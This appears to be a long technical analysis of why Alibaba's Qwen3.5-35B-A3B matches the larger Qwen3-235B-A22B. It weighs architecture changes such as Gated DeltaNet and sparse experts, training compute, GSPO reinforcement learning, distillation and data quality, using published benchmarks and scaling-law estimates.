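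Merrill and colleagues got a more favourable result with a dense model. The Allen Institute for AI had already trained Olmo 3, a Transformer with 7 billion parameters. Merrill's team replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet and trained the new model, Olmo Hybrid, in nearly the same way on up to 6 trillion tokens. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer tokens and its prediction error on web text with 35 per cent fewer. After all stages of initial training, it scored 41.7 on MMLU-Pro, against 37.2 for Olmo 3. Its mathematics and programming scores were about a point higher.

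Olmo Hybrid replaced layers that could attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, while Moonshot's model replaced layers that could attend to the whole text. The Olmo experiment therefore compared Gated DeltaNet with a weaker alternative, which may explain part of its larger gain. The 235B model uses full attention, so Moonshot's comparison is closer to Alibaba's case in this respect as well as in size.

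To find out what kind of gain a hybrid offers, Merrill and colleagues also trained a series of smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the usual scaling law to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss (the average prediction error, whose exponential is perplexity), *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The exponents *α* and *β* are fixed and unrelated to the gates. A smaller *A* means that a design uses its parameters more efficiently, and a smaller *B* means that it uses its data more efficiently. *B* was clearly lower for the hybrid (83.7) than for the Transformer (94.9), but the difference in *A* (70.1 versus 71.8) was within the margin of error.

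The hybrid's measurable advantage was thus that it needed less training data. The team projects that a Transformer with 7 billion parameters needs 1.7 times as many tokens as a hybrid of the same size to reach the same loss. The curves don't clearly show that the hybrid needs fewer parameters, and for long training runs they show the Transformer needing fewer. Alibaba's claim is about needing fewer parameters, so this advantage supports it less than a reduction in parameters would.

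Better initial training doesn't guarantee a better finished model either. When the team gave Olmo Hybrid part of Olmo 3's post-training, the model kept its lead over Olmo 3 on knowledge but fell behind on long reasoning. After the first stage, Olmo Hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU to Olmo 3's 74.9, but 66.2 on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest to Olmo 3's 69.6. After the last stage, without written reasoning, Olmo Hybrid scored 10.1 on the contest and Olmo 3 scored 23.5. The team had designed that training for Olmo 3 and expected new data to help. Alibaba's strong reasoning scores show that a hybrid can learn to reason well, but achieving them required a training method that suits a hybrid.

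### Gains in speed

The reduction in computation on long texts is easier to demonstrate. A Gated DeltaNet layer does the same amount of work for the millionth token as for the tenth, and doesn't need a growing store of keys and values. In Moonshot's tests, the hybrids took about as long as full attention to process inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, so someone who asks short questions would notice little difference. Kimi Linear was 2.3 times as fast as full attention at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at 1 million, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's processing times were almost identical to Kimi Linear's.

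Alibaba describes the hybrid design mainly as a way to save time and money. In the model's introduction, reproduced on LM Studio's *Qwen3.5 35B* page, it credits the combination of Gated DeltaNet and mixture-of-experts with high throughput and low latency and cost. It attributes the model's parity with Qwen3 to training on text and images together. The launch post goes further, claiming that architecture helps a small model *outperform* a large one.

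A faster architecture can improve quality indirectly, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate very many attempts. Merrill and colleagues estimated that generating about 1.7 million attempts of 32,000 tokens each would take 44,200 hours of processor time with Olmo Hybrid and 73,800 with Olmo 3. The hybrid needed a slower setting for accurate results, which raised its estimate to 58,900 hours, still 20 per cent less than Olmo 3's. However, the comparison favours the hybrid because Olmo 3 stores unusually many keys and values. A developer could use the saved time for more training. The resulting improvement would be due to both the architecture and the reinforcement learning, and comparing finished models could not show how much each contributed.

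### Qwen3-Next

Alibaba tested the new design in 2025 on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which has 80 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* reports that the team trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, drawn evenly from the 36 trillion used for Qwen3. The comparison is the most informative one from inside the company because better data can't explain the results.

The Qwen3-Next base model beat the dense Qwen3-32B on most benchmarks with 9.3 per cent of the training compute. It also clearly beat Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same number of active parameters and uses ordinary attention. But Qwen3-Next also has 2.7 times as many total parameters, output gates, several changes to make training more stable, and training to predict several tokens ahead. Because Alibaba changed all of this together, the result is evidence for the combination but doesn't show how much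 each change contributed.

Qwen3-Next has 3 billion active parameters, compared with 32 billion for Qwen3-32B, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. Its training therefore needed only about 4 per cent of the arithmetic. But it used more than twice that share of Qwen3-32B's processor time, so the practical saving was smaller than the theoretical one.

After post-training, the non-thinking version of Qwen3-Next nearly matched Instruct-2507, and the thinking version came close to Thinking-2507. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, the non-thinking version beat Instruct-2507 at lengths up to 256,000 tokens. The post's closing summary describes Qwen3-Next as "on par" with the 235B model in both modes, which is slightly stronger than the post's own description of the thinking results. Alibaba had therefore almost matched the 235B model several months before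 Qwen3.5, with a seventh of its active parameters and a third of its total parameters.

### Routing and load balancing

The 35B model also divides its parameters into more, smaller experts. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture* shows how a layer combines the experts' outputs in the model's successor, which has the same layout. Softmax turns the router's scores into proportions. The layer rescales the eight largest to sum to one, then uses them to weight the corresponding experts' outputs before adding them. The shared expert has its own gate.

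A router tends to waste experts if left alone. If a few experts do slightly better at the start, the router sends them more tokens, so they learn more and get chosen even more often. The others still take up memory but contribute little. Developers prevent this with load balancing, which adds a penalty during training when some experts receive far more tokens than others.

Alibaba calculates this balance over all the texts in a training step rather than over each small group of them. One group might consist entirely of computer code, and forcing it to use every expert equally would stop any expert from specialising in code. For Qwen3-Next, Alibaba also adjusted the router's starting values so that every expert had an equal chance of being chosen early in training. Alibaba found that with global balancing, adding experts while keeping the number in use constant steadily reduced the training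 loss.

### Total and active parameters in scaling studies

Researchers outside Alibaba have also found that adding experts improves a model with little extra computation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) varied sparsity, the degree to which a model leaves its experts unused, at five training budgets. At every budget, a sparser design reached a lower loss, and the best model had more total parameters and fewer active ones. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out that adding experts takes more memory.

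More sparsity is not better in every respect. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) defines sparsity *S* as the share of experts that a token doesn't use. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives the scaling law from that line of work as

*L* = *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β* + *c*/(1 − *S*)^*λ* + *d*/((1 − *S*)^*δ* *N*^*γ*) + *e*

where *N* is the total number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The third and fourth terms grow as *S* approaches 1. For a model of a given total size, using fewer experts therefore makes predictions worse. Sparsity pays off when the developer uses the saved computation for a larger total or for more training.

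*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, puts even more weight on active parameters. It derives an upper bound on the error under simplifying assumptions. In that bound, the error from a model's limited capacity depends only on the active parameters, and the number of experts matters only through a small routing term. Real models can do better than the bound, and the experiments show that they do, since adding inactive experts reduces their loss.

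None of these studies offers a way to cut both total and active parameters without losing quality. Sparsity reduces active parameters in exchange for a larger total. Qwen3-Next made that trade, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has only about one-seventh as many of each as Qwen3-235B-A22B.

### Why the active share hardly changed

The 35B model isn't much sparser overall than the 235B model, even though it uses half as large a share of its routed experts. For each token, it uses 8 of 256 routed experts (3.1 per cent), while the 235B model uses 8 of 128 (6.3 per cent). Its active parameters are 8.6 per cent of its total, compared with 9.4 per cent for the 235B model.

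The reason is that every token uses the attention layers and the part that scores the vocabulary, however few experts the router selects. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) accordingly applies the saving from sparsity only to the experts. For the 235B model, two equations give the split. If the experts hold *x* billion parameters and the rest of the model *y* billion, then

*x* + *y* = 235 and *x*/16 + *y* = 22

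which gives *x* = 227 and *y* = 8. For the 35B model the specification is enough. Each expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 512 numbers (the width of 2,048 is listed in *Architectural Comparison*, a user's post about the two latest versions), or 3.1 million parameters. With 256 experts in each of 40 layers, that makes 32.2 billion.

| | 235B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routed experts used | 6.3% | 3.1% |
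| Active parameters in those experts | 14.2 billion (6.0% of total) | 1.0 billion (2.9% of total) |
| Active parameters elsewhere | 7.8 billion (3.3% of total) | 2.0 billion (5.7% of total) |
| All active parameters | 22 billion (9.4% of total) | 3 billion (8.6% of total) |

About two thirds of the 35B model's work on each token is done outside the routed experts, compared with about one third in the 235B model, so selecting fewer experts would save little more. Alibaba has used greater sparsity in larger models, where this fixed work is a smaller share of the total. Qwen3-Next activates 3.7 per cent of its parameters. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an August 2026 preview of the Qwen4 design, activates 6 billion of 125 billion, or 4.8 per cent, not counting a separate lookup table of 51 billion (SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

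### The square-root rule

People who run open models often estimate how large a dense model would have to be to match a mixture of experts. A common rule of thumb multiplies the total by the active parameters and takes the square root:

- For the 35B model, √(35 × 3) = 10 billion.
- For the 235B model, √(235 × 22) = 72 billion.

By this rule, Alibaba's claim is that the equivalent of a 10-billion-parameter dense model beats the equivalent of a 72-billion one.

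The rule is weak. It has no derivation, and it doesn't account for data, training or the number of experts. It equates Qwen3-Next with a dense model of 15 billion parameters, but Alibaba found Qwen3-Next slightly better than the dense Qwen3-32B, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. Mixtral, an older model with 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, should be equivalent to a dense model of 25 billion, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as matching Llama 2 with 70 billion. Alibaba Cloud rates Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as similar to Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model nearly three times the size that the rule predicts. In all three cases the rule's estimate is too low by a factor of two or more, though differences in training explain some of this, particularly for Mixtral.

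The weakness hardly matters for comparing the 35B and 235B models. The 235B model is about seven times larger in both total and active parameters, so any rule that averages the two ratios gives about the same gap. But the rule can't predict which model is better, because it treats a parameter in a 2025 design as equal to one in a 2026 design.

### How much of the gap the design can explain

The gains in loss can be roughly converted into parameters. Merrill and colleagues list a loss of 2.17 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 2.02 for the 32-billion version, so multiplying the parameters by 4.6 reduced the loss by 0.15. Olmo Hybrid, with 7 billion parameters, had a loss of 2.14, about a fifth of the way from 2.17 to 2.02. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, that improvement is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many parameters.

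The same conversion works for the output gate, since loss is the logarithm of perplexity, but it is less reliable because Qiu and colleagues used different test texts.

| Change | Model and training | Equivalent increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet in three layers of four | 7 billion, dense, about 5.5 trillion tokens | 1.4 times |
| Output gate, against extra heads of equal size | 15 billion, mixture of experts, 400 billion tokens | 1.4 times |
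| Output gate | 1.7 billion, dense, 3.5 trillion tokens | 1.1 times |

If the two changes help independently, together they have the same effect as using 1.5 to 2 times as many parameters. If Moonshot's tie is the better guide to Gated DeltaNet, only the gate helps, and the range falls to 1.1 to 1.4 times. The sevenfold gap in parameters is 2.8 doublings, so these changes account for one doubling at most. Other parts of the design, such as the smaller experts, may also help, but there is no comparable measurement for them.

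Qwen3-Next suggests a higher upper limit on the design's contribution. Alibaba used the new design and the old data to cut total parameters from 235 billion to 80 billion, a factor of 2.9. The design alone probably accounts for less than that, because some of the credit must go to post-training and the thinking version still fell slightly short of Thinking-2507. The design may explain more of the reduction in computation, because Qwen3-Next already had only 3 billion active parameters, although its 80 billion total parameters helped to compensate for the low active count, as the scaling studies would predict.

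The 35B model has the same kinds of layers as Qwen3-Next, half as many experts in each, and less than half the total parameters. Alibaba made this second reduction, from 80 to 35 billion, without a major change in architecture, so the data and training must explain most of it. A direct test would be to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is nearly the same size but has the older design, with Qwen3.5's data and methods, but Alibaba hasn't published one.

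## What is known about the training data and reinforcement learning

The new architecture probably helps no more than doubling the model's size would, so training must make up for most of the sevenfold size difference between the 35B and 235B models. Alibaba credits better data and reinforcement learning, but it has published few details of either for Qwen3.5, and no experiment that separates their effects. The best evidence comes from Qwen3, the previous generation. Reinforcement learning on general tasks improved Qwen3 most at using tools and following instructions, which is also where the 35B model does best. Small Qwen3 models also learned more by imitating larger models than by reinforcement learning, with a tenth of the compute. Alibaba probably trained the 35B model partly by imitation too, and if so, some of its improvement came from a larger model.

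### What Alibaba has disclosed

Alibaba promised a technical report in its February 2026 launch post for Qwen3.5 but doesn't seem to have published one. SemiAnalysis states that there is no formal report. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (November 2026) cites only the launch post for Qwen3.5, although it cites full reports for Qwen3 and several rival models.

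The launch post is about the 397B model and has only a few lines on data. The table compares the post and a company statement from the same day with what Alibaba disclosed about Qwen3.

| | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 36 trillion tokens | No figure |
| Languages and dialects | 119 | 201 |
| Text with images | Used for separate vision models | "Trillions" of tokens, more than for Qwen3 |
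| Sources | Kinds of text only | Kinds of data only |
| Text written by other models | Trillions of tokens from Qwen2.5 models | Not mentioned |
| Filtering | Labels for educational value, field and safety | "Stricter filtering" |
| Post-training | Four stages, described in detail | A few sentences on reinforcement learning |

Alibaba was not very open about Qwen3 either. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which relies on the Qwen3 documents, gives the company no points for disclosing how it acquires data, which public datasets it uses, how it crawls the web or what it licenses, but does give it points for disclosing the size of the dataset and the sources of synthetic data (text written by other models). By the same standard, the Qwen3.5 launch post would lose those points too. DeepLearning.AI lists training data and methods as undisclosed for Qwen3.5, in *Qwen3.5 Outperforms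 Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, and for a later flagship, in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

Alibaba says the added languages include Hawaiian and Fijian. To handle more languages, the company also enlarged the vocabulary from about 150,000 to 250,000 tokens, so the same text takes fewer tokens. Alibaba Cloud reports an improvement of 10 to 60 per cent for most languages.

### Learning from text and images together

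Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on text and images together from an early stage, an approach it calls early fusion. An encoder turns each image patch into a list of numbers like the one that represents a text token, and the model processes both in one sequence. The alternative is to train a language model first and attach the encoder afterwards.

Alibaba added sound to Qwen3.5 at a late stage. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes freezing the language model, training an audio encoder to work with it, and then training everything together on about 4 trillion more tokens. The larger Omni model scored lower than its text-and-image counterpart on 12 of 14 text tests, by up to five points, although Alibaba describes the two as on par. Other parts of the training also differed, and adding sound late is not the same as adding images early. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that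 training on other media improves a model's performance on text.

Early fusion and extra image data are therefore a more convincing explanation for the 35B model's lead over the 235B vision model than for its results against Thinking-2507. Alibaba hasn't published a comparison between early fusion and the alternative on the same data.

### How much computation the training took

A common estimate of the computation needed for initial training is

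*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* confirms the figure of 36 trillion tokens, so the 235B model needed about 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Alibaba hasn't said how many tokens it used for the 35B model, so the table gives the result for several possibilities.

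| Training tokens | Operations for the 35B model | Share of the 235B model's total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 6% |
| 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10²³ | 14% |
| 100 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| 264 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

The launch post's only hint about the amount of training data is that the 8-bit number format Alibaba used in training remained stable over "tens of trillions of tokens". Even with 100 trillion tokens, training the 35B model would have taken well under half the computation used for the 235B model. Alibaba therefore almost certainly used far less computation to train the new model itself, and didn't make up for its smaller size simply by training it for longer.

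The formula agrees with one of Alibaba's comparisons. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used a third as many training tokens as its 397B predecessor and roughly a ninth of the computation. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 6 billion active parameters and its predecessor has 17 billion, so the formula gives 6/17 × 1/3, or about 1/8.5.

The estimate leaves out several costs. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate attempts as well as learn from them, at a total of about eight operations per active parameter per token. A run of the size that the Olmo Hybrid team costed, about 54 billion tokens, would take 1.3 × 10²¹ operations with the 35B model, only 0.2 per cent of initial training on 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba may have used far more, but reinforcement learning would need about 27 trillion tokens to match the initial training.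 (It takes a larger share of processor time than of operations, because generating text uses processors less efficiently.)

The computation used to train the 35B model's teacher, a larger model, could matter much more. If that teacher was the 397B model, and Alibaba trained both on 36 trillion tokens, the teacher's initial training took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations and the two together took 4.3 × 10²⁴, about nine tenths of the 235B model's total. Alibaba would have trained the 397B model anyway and could use it to teach several smaller ones, so it would be unfair to attribute all of the teacher's computation to the 35B model. But a developer without such a teacher couldn't produce the same model using only the computation that went into training the 35B model itself.

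### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

On checkable tasks, a program can score the model's attempts, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code. The model attempts each problem several times, and the reinforcement learning algorithm compares each attempt with the others:

*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

Here *r* is an attempt's score and *A* is its advantage. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four attempts is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

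Training on a small set of good problems can improve a model's scores considerably. For the original Qwen3-235B-A22B, Alibaba collected 3,995 problems whose answers could be checked automatically, and 170 training steps raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 70.1 to 85.1.

For agent tasks, the developer builds an environment, such as a simulated company database or a computer with faulty software. The model issues commands and receives the results, often over many turns, and its score depends on whether the task succeeds. *Maco-RL* (2026), for example, describes one project that trained Qwen3.8-27B on 20,875 tasks in four environments. Of these, 4,773 involved fixing reported problems in public software, and an attempt could run to about 98,000 tokens. In another environment, the project kept only the 6,412 of 13,852 tasks that had a success rate of at most seven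 in eight.

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba first trained Qwen3-32B on reasoning problems, then taught it to answer with or without thinking, and finally gave it reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task, including tool use. The table compares the report's thinking-mode scores for the model before and after this last stage.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
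| ToolUse (Alibaba's own test) | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Multi-IF (instructions in several languages) | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| BFCL v3 (calls to outside tools) | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 67.2 | 65.7 |

Alibaba tested the same model before and after, so neither size nor architecture can explain the changes. They resemble the 35B model's results against Thinking-2507, with large gains in agent work and instruction following, little change in knowledge, and slight losses in coding. This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning explains much of the 35B model's lead on agent tests. It also suggests that something else explains how a model a seventh of the size keeps up on science and mathematics.

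### The GSPO algorithm

Generating attempts takes a lot of compute, so developers use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the attempts. The algorithm corrects for this with an importance ratio, which is the probability of some text under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. GRPO, an earlier algorithm that Alibaba used for the original Qwen3, calculates a separate ratio for every token.

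Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argued that this correction can't work token by token, because it relies on averaging over many samples and each position in an answer provides only one. The ratios instead add noise, which builds up over long answers and can ruin a model beyond repair. Their algorithm, GSPO, which they developed at Qwen, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

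*s* = (*P*ₙₑᵥᵥ / *P*ₒₗₔ)^(1/*n*)

*P*ₙₑᵥᵥ and *P*ₒₗₔ are the probabilities of the complete answer under the updated and old models, and *n* is its length in tokens. The exponent makes *s* the typical change per token, so that long and short answers are comparable. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase the average, over all attempts, of

min(*sA*, clip(*s*, 1 − *ε*₁, 1 + *ε*₂) × *A*)

where clip keeps *s* within the stated range. Once the updated model has made a good answer sufficiently more likely, or a bad one sufficiently less likely, that answer stops affecting the update.

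Suppose a good answer has two tokens, and an update has doubled the probability of one and halved that of the other. GRPO would use ratios of 2 and 0.5, so it would treat the tokens differently. In GSPO, *s* is the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1, so both tokens count equally.

Zheng and colleagues set *ε*₁ to 0.0003 and *ε*₂ to 0.0004. These limits apply to the average token, so a good answer of 10,000 tokens can become about 55 times as likely (1.0004 to the power of 10,000) before it stops contributing to training.

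GSPO suits mixtures of experts because small updates can change which experts the router selects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10 per cent of the experts used for a given answer changed after each update. A token's probability can then jump even though the answer as a whole is about as likely as before. With GRPO, Alibaba had to record the old choice of experts and reuse it when calculating the ratios, which took extra memory and communication. GSPO trained stably without this step, and improved more than GRPO with the same amount of computation.

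Outside researchers have questioned parts of GSPO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested a close variant on Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without the importance ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This suggests the benefit comes from dropping whole answers whose probability has changed too much. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a single ratio per answer obscures which tokens earned the reward.

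*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that a few extreme tokens can still dominate the ratio. If one token's probability halves in a 10,000-token answer and nothing else changes, *s* falls by 0.007 per cent. In a 1,000-token answer it falls by 0.07 per cent, more than the lower limit allows, so that single token would stop a bad answer from contributing to training.

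GSPO probably doesn't explain the 35B model's advantage. Zheng and colleagues published it in July 2025 and credited it with improvements in "the latest Qwen3 models". Alibaba released Thinking-2507 the same month, so the older model probably benefited from it too. Alibaba has confirmed using GSPO to train the part of Qwen3.5-Omni that generates speech, but the Qwen3.5 launch post doesn't mention it. The post does list a technique for replaying the router's choices, so Alibaba evidently still found some form of replay useful.

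### More tasks and environments

Alibaba says Qwen3.5 differs from Qwen3 mainly in the amount and variety of its reinforcement learning. Alibaba Cloud attributes the post-training gains to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". It says the team made the environments harder and more general instead of aiming at particular tests.

For reinforcement learning, Alibaba built a system in which some processors generate attempts while others update the model, so neither group has to wait. The model therefore learns from slightly out-of-date attempts, and the system limits how old they can be. Alibaba reports that this and other changes made training three to five times as fast. The system can handle on the order of a million environments and supports Qwen3.5 models of every size, but Alibaba doesn't say how much of this capacity it used for the 35B model.

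The launch post for the 397B model includes a chart of agent performance rising as Alibaba added training environments. The chart plots the model's average rank on five agent tests. That rank depends on which other models are included, so it can't show how many points the training added. Alibaba has left the results for other kinds of task to a promised technical report.

### Distillation

Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones in two steps. The small model (the student) first learned from answers written by larger models (the teachers). In the second step, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities closer to a teacher's.

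This gives the student far more information than reinforcement learning does. A checker gives one score for an answer of perhaps 10,000 tokens, without identifying which tokens raised or lowered it. A teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 10,000 positions. Because the student writes the answers itself, it also learns how to continue from its own mistakes.

Alibaba compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, using only mathematics and programming problems. Both started from a model already trained on larger models' answers.

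| | Start | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on all five tests with a tenth of the processor time. The comparison covers only one small model, and the hours listed include training the student but not creating the teacher. But for a company that already has a large model, distillation looks like a much better way to train a small one.

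### Whether Alibaba distilled the 35B model

Alibaba hasn't said whether it distilled the 35B model from a larger one, but its past practice suggests it did. The model's closest counterpart in the previous generation, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was distilled from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. In November 2025, three months before Qwen3.5, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* again credited distillation from stronger models for the quality of the small Qwen3-VL models.

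The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* comes closest to describing post-training in the Qwen3.5 generation, and distillation is central to the process it describes. The team trained separate specialist models in areas such as coding, agent work and vision, used them to generate examples, and trained one model on those examples. The specialists all came from the same Qwen3.5 base model, so this method combines skills and doesn't necessarily pass them from a large model to a small one. Alibaba could have trained the 35B model this way without a larger teacher.

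On balance, it would be surprising if Alibaba had given up distillation from larger models, which worked better and took a tenth of the compute. If the 35B model did learn from the 122B or 397B model, Alibaba's contrast between better training and more parameters is misleading, because the larger model's extra parameters helped produce the small model's ability. The small model would still be just as good and cost just as little to run, but the result would show only that Alibaba can compress a large model's abilities into a small one, not that it could have reached the same level without the large model.

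Distillation can also happen through the training data. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3's pretraining. If it did the same for Qwen3.5 with stronger models, "data quality" partly reflects how good those models were.

### Better data at a fixed size

The ideal test of data quality would be to train the same architecture on equal amounts of old and new data. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba runs experiments like this on small models to decide how to mix its data. It hasn't published results that would isolate the effect of data in Qwen3.5.

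The closest published comparison is between the base versions of Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. They are the same size and have similar architectures, but Qwen3 had twice as many training tokens, three stages of pretraining, and more text on science, programming and reasoning.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 83.3 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 55.1 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
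| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 33.6 | 39.8 | 36.2 |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 57.7 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| MultiPL-E (programming) | 58.3 | 67.1 | 58.7 |

Alibaba considers Qwen3-32B comparable to Qwen2.5-72B, so the changes had about the same effect as multiplying the parameters by 2.25. The gain is small on MMLU, which depends heavily on memorised knowledge, and large on tests that also need reasoning or programming. Since the amount of data doubled, better data quality accounts for only part of the gain.

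If data improved by the same factor between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, then data and architecture together would be equivalent to having 2.5 to 4.5 times as many parameters. Post-training would have to contribute the remaining factor of 1.6 to 2.8 to close a sevenfold gap in parameters. This estimate is rough because one generation's gain may not repeat in the next, but under it no single cause has to make an implausibly large contribution.

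Qwen3.5 had improved on Qwen3 before any reinforcement learning. Alibaba reports that the base version (before post-training) of the 397B model scored 76.0 on MMLU-Pro and 58.0 on SuperGPQA, compared with 67.7 and 42.8 for the base version of the 235B model. The 397B model has more total parameters, but size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scored only 67.6 on MMLU-Pro.

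These base scores overstate the lasting benefit, though. The gap between the base models was 15 points on SuperGPQA and 8 on MMLU-Pro, but the gap between the finished 397B model and Thinking-2507 was only 5.5 and 3.4 points. Alibaba put more reasoning data into Qwen3.5's initial training, so its base model may already have had skills that the 235B model acquired only in post-training.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

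On one view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, while initial training and distillation set the limit on what it can do. Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3-8B offers some support for this. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 67.6 but left pass@64, the percentage of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts, at 90.0. On-policy distillation raised pass@64 to 93.3. On AIME 2025, pass@64 stayed at 83.3 after reinforcement learning and rose to 86.7 after distillation.

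The two measures can diverge because a model that solves a problem only 5 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raised its success rate to 90 per cent would help users greatly but hardly change pass@64.

However, the evidence is limited. Each contest has 30 problems, and distillation's advantage in pass@64 is one extra problem in each year. The starting model could already solve 27 of the 30 problems from 2024, so reinforcement learning could add at most three more. A test with many problems the starting model never solves would be more informative, as would a longer training run.

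The distinction between reliability and new ability also matters less for agent tasks, because reinforcement learning that only makes each step more reliable can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90 per cent of the time completes the whole task 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task 82 per cent of the time.

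In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka describes a later small model, built on the older Qwen2.5-Coder, as a useful example of how much post-training can improve performance on problems whose answers can be checked reliably. The model's developers combined reinforcement learning with self-distillation and synthetic data, and Raschka notes that nobody can say how much each contributed. They also didn't train the model for tool use, so it provides no evidence about the tasks on which the 35B model gained most.

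If reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability, the 35B model must have been able to solve most of the science and mathematics problems it now gets right before reinforcement learning, because of better data or a larger teacher. Thinking-2507 had reinforcement learning too, so reinforcement learning can explain the 35B model's advantage only if the 35B model had more of it or a better kind. Giving the 235B base model the same post-training as the 35B model would show how much of the improvement depends on the new base model, but Alibaba hasn't published such a test.

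## Successive models of the same size

Alibaba retrained the 235B model between April and July 2025 and the 35B model between February and April 2026, keeping the size and design of each. Comparing the versions is a rough substitute for a controlled experiment on training. If the later version scores higher, the gain must come from training or from the way testers ran the models.

Comparing such pairs can't show which part of training caused a difference in scores. The newer model may have been trained on more or better text, with more reinforcement learning, or with a larger teacher. It may also reason for longer before it answers, which can raise its scores but uses more computation per answer.

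### The July 2025 update to the 235B model

Epoch AI gives the original Qwen3-235B-A22B of April 2025 an index score of 138 and its Thinking-2507 update 143. The update scored higher on GPQA Diamond (80 per cent against 71), on questions about long stories (75 against 68) and on unusual machine-learning tasks (41 against 37), but slightly lower on forecasting events (61.9 against 63.7).

Five points is a substantial gain on this index. By Epoch's formula, if the April model scored 50 per cent on a benchmark, Thinking-2507 should score 60 per cent where the slope is 0.08 and 74 per cent where it is 0.21. The hosted 35B model is only one point above Thinking-2507. Within a generation, size also seems to make a difference of less than five points. In Epoch's earlier calculation, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored about three points more than the hosted 35B model, with 11 times as many total parameters.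 All these scores are uncertain by several points, but Alibaba's own GPQA Diamond results show a similar gain of ten percentage points for the July update.

The 35B model scores six points more than the April model, but Alibaba had already gained five of those points by July 2025 with an update that kept the old design. On this measure, Qwen3.5 therefore mostly let Alibaba reach the July level with a much smaller model.

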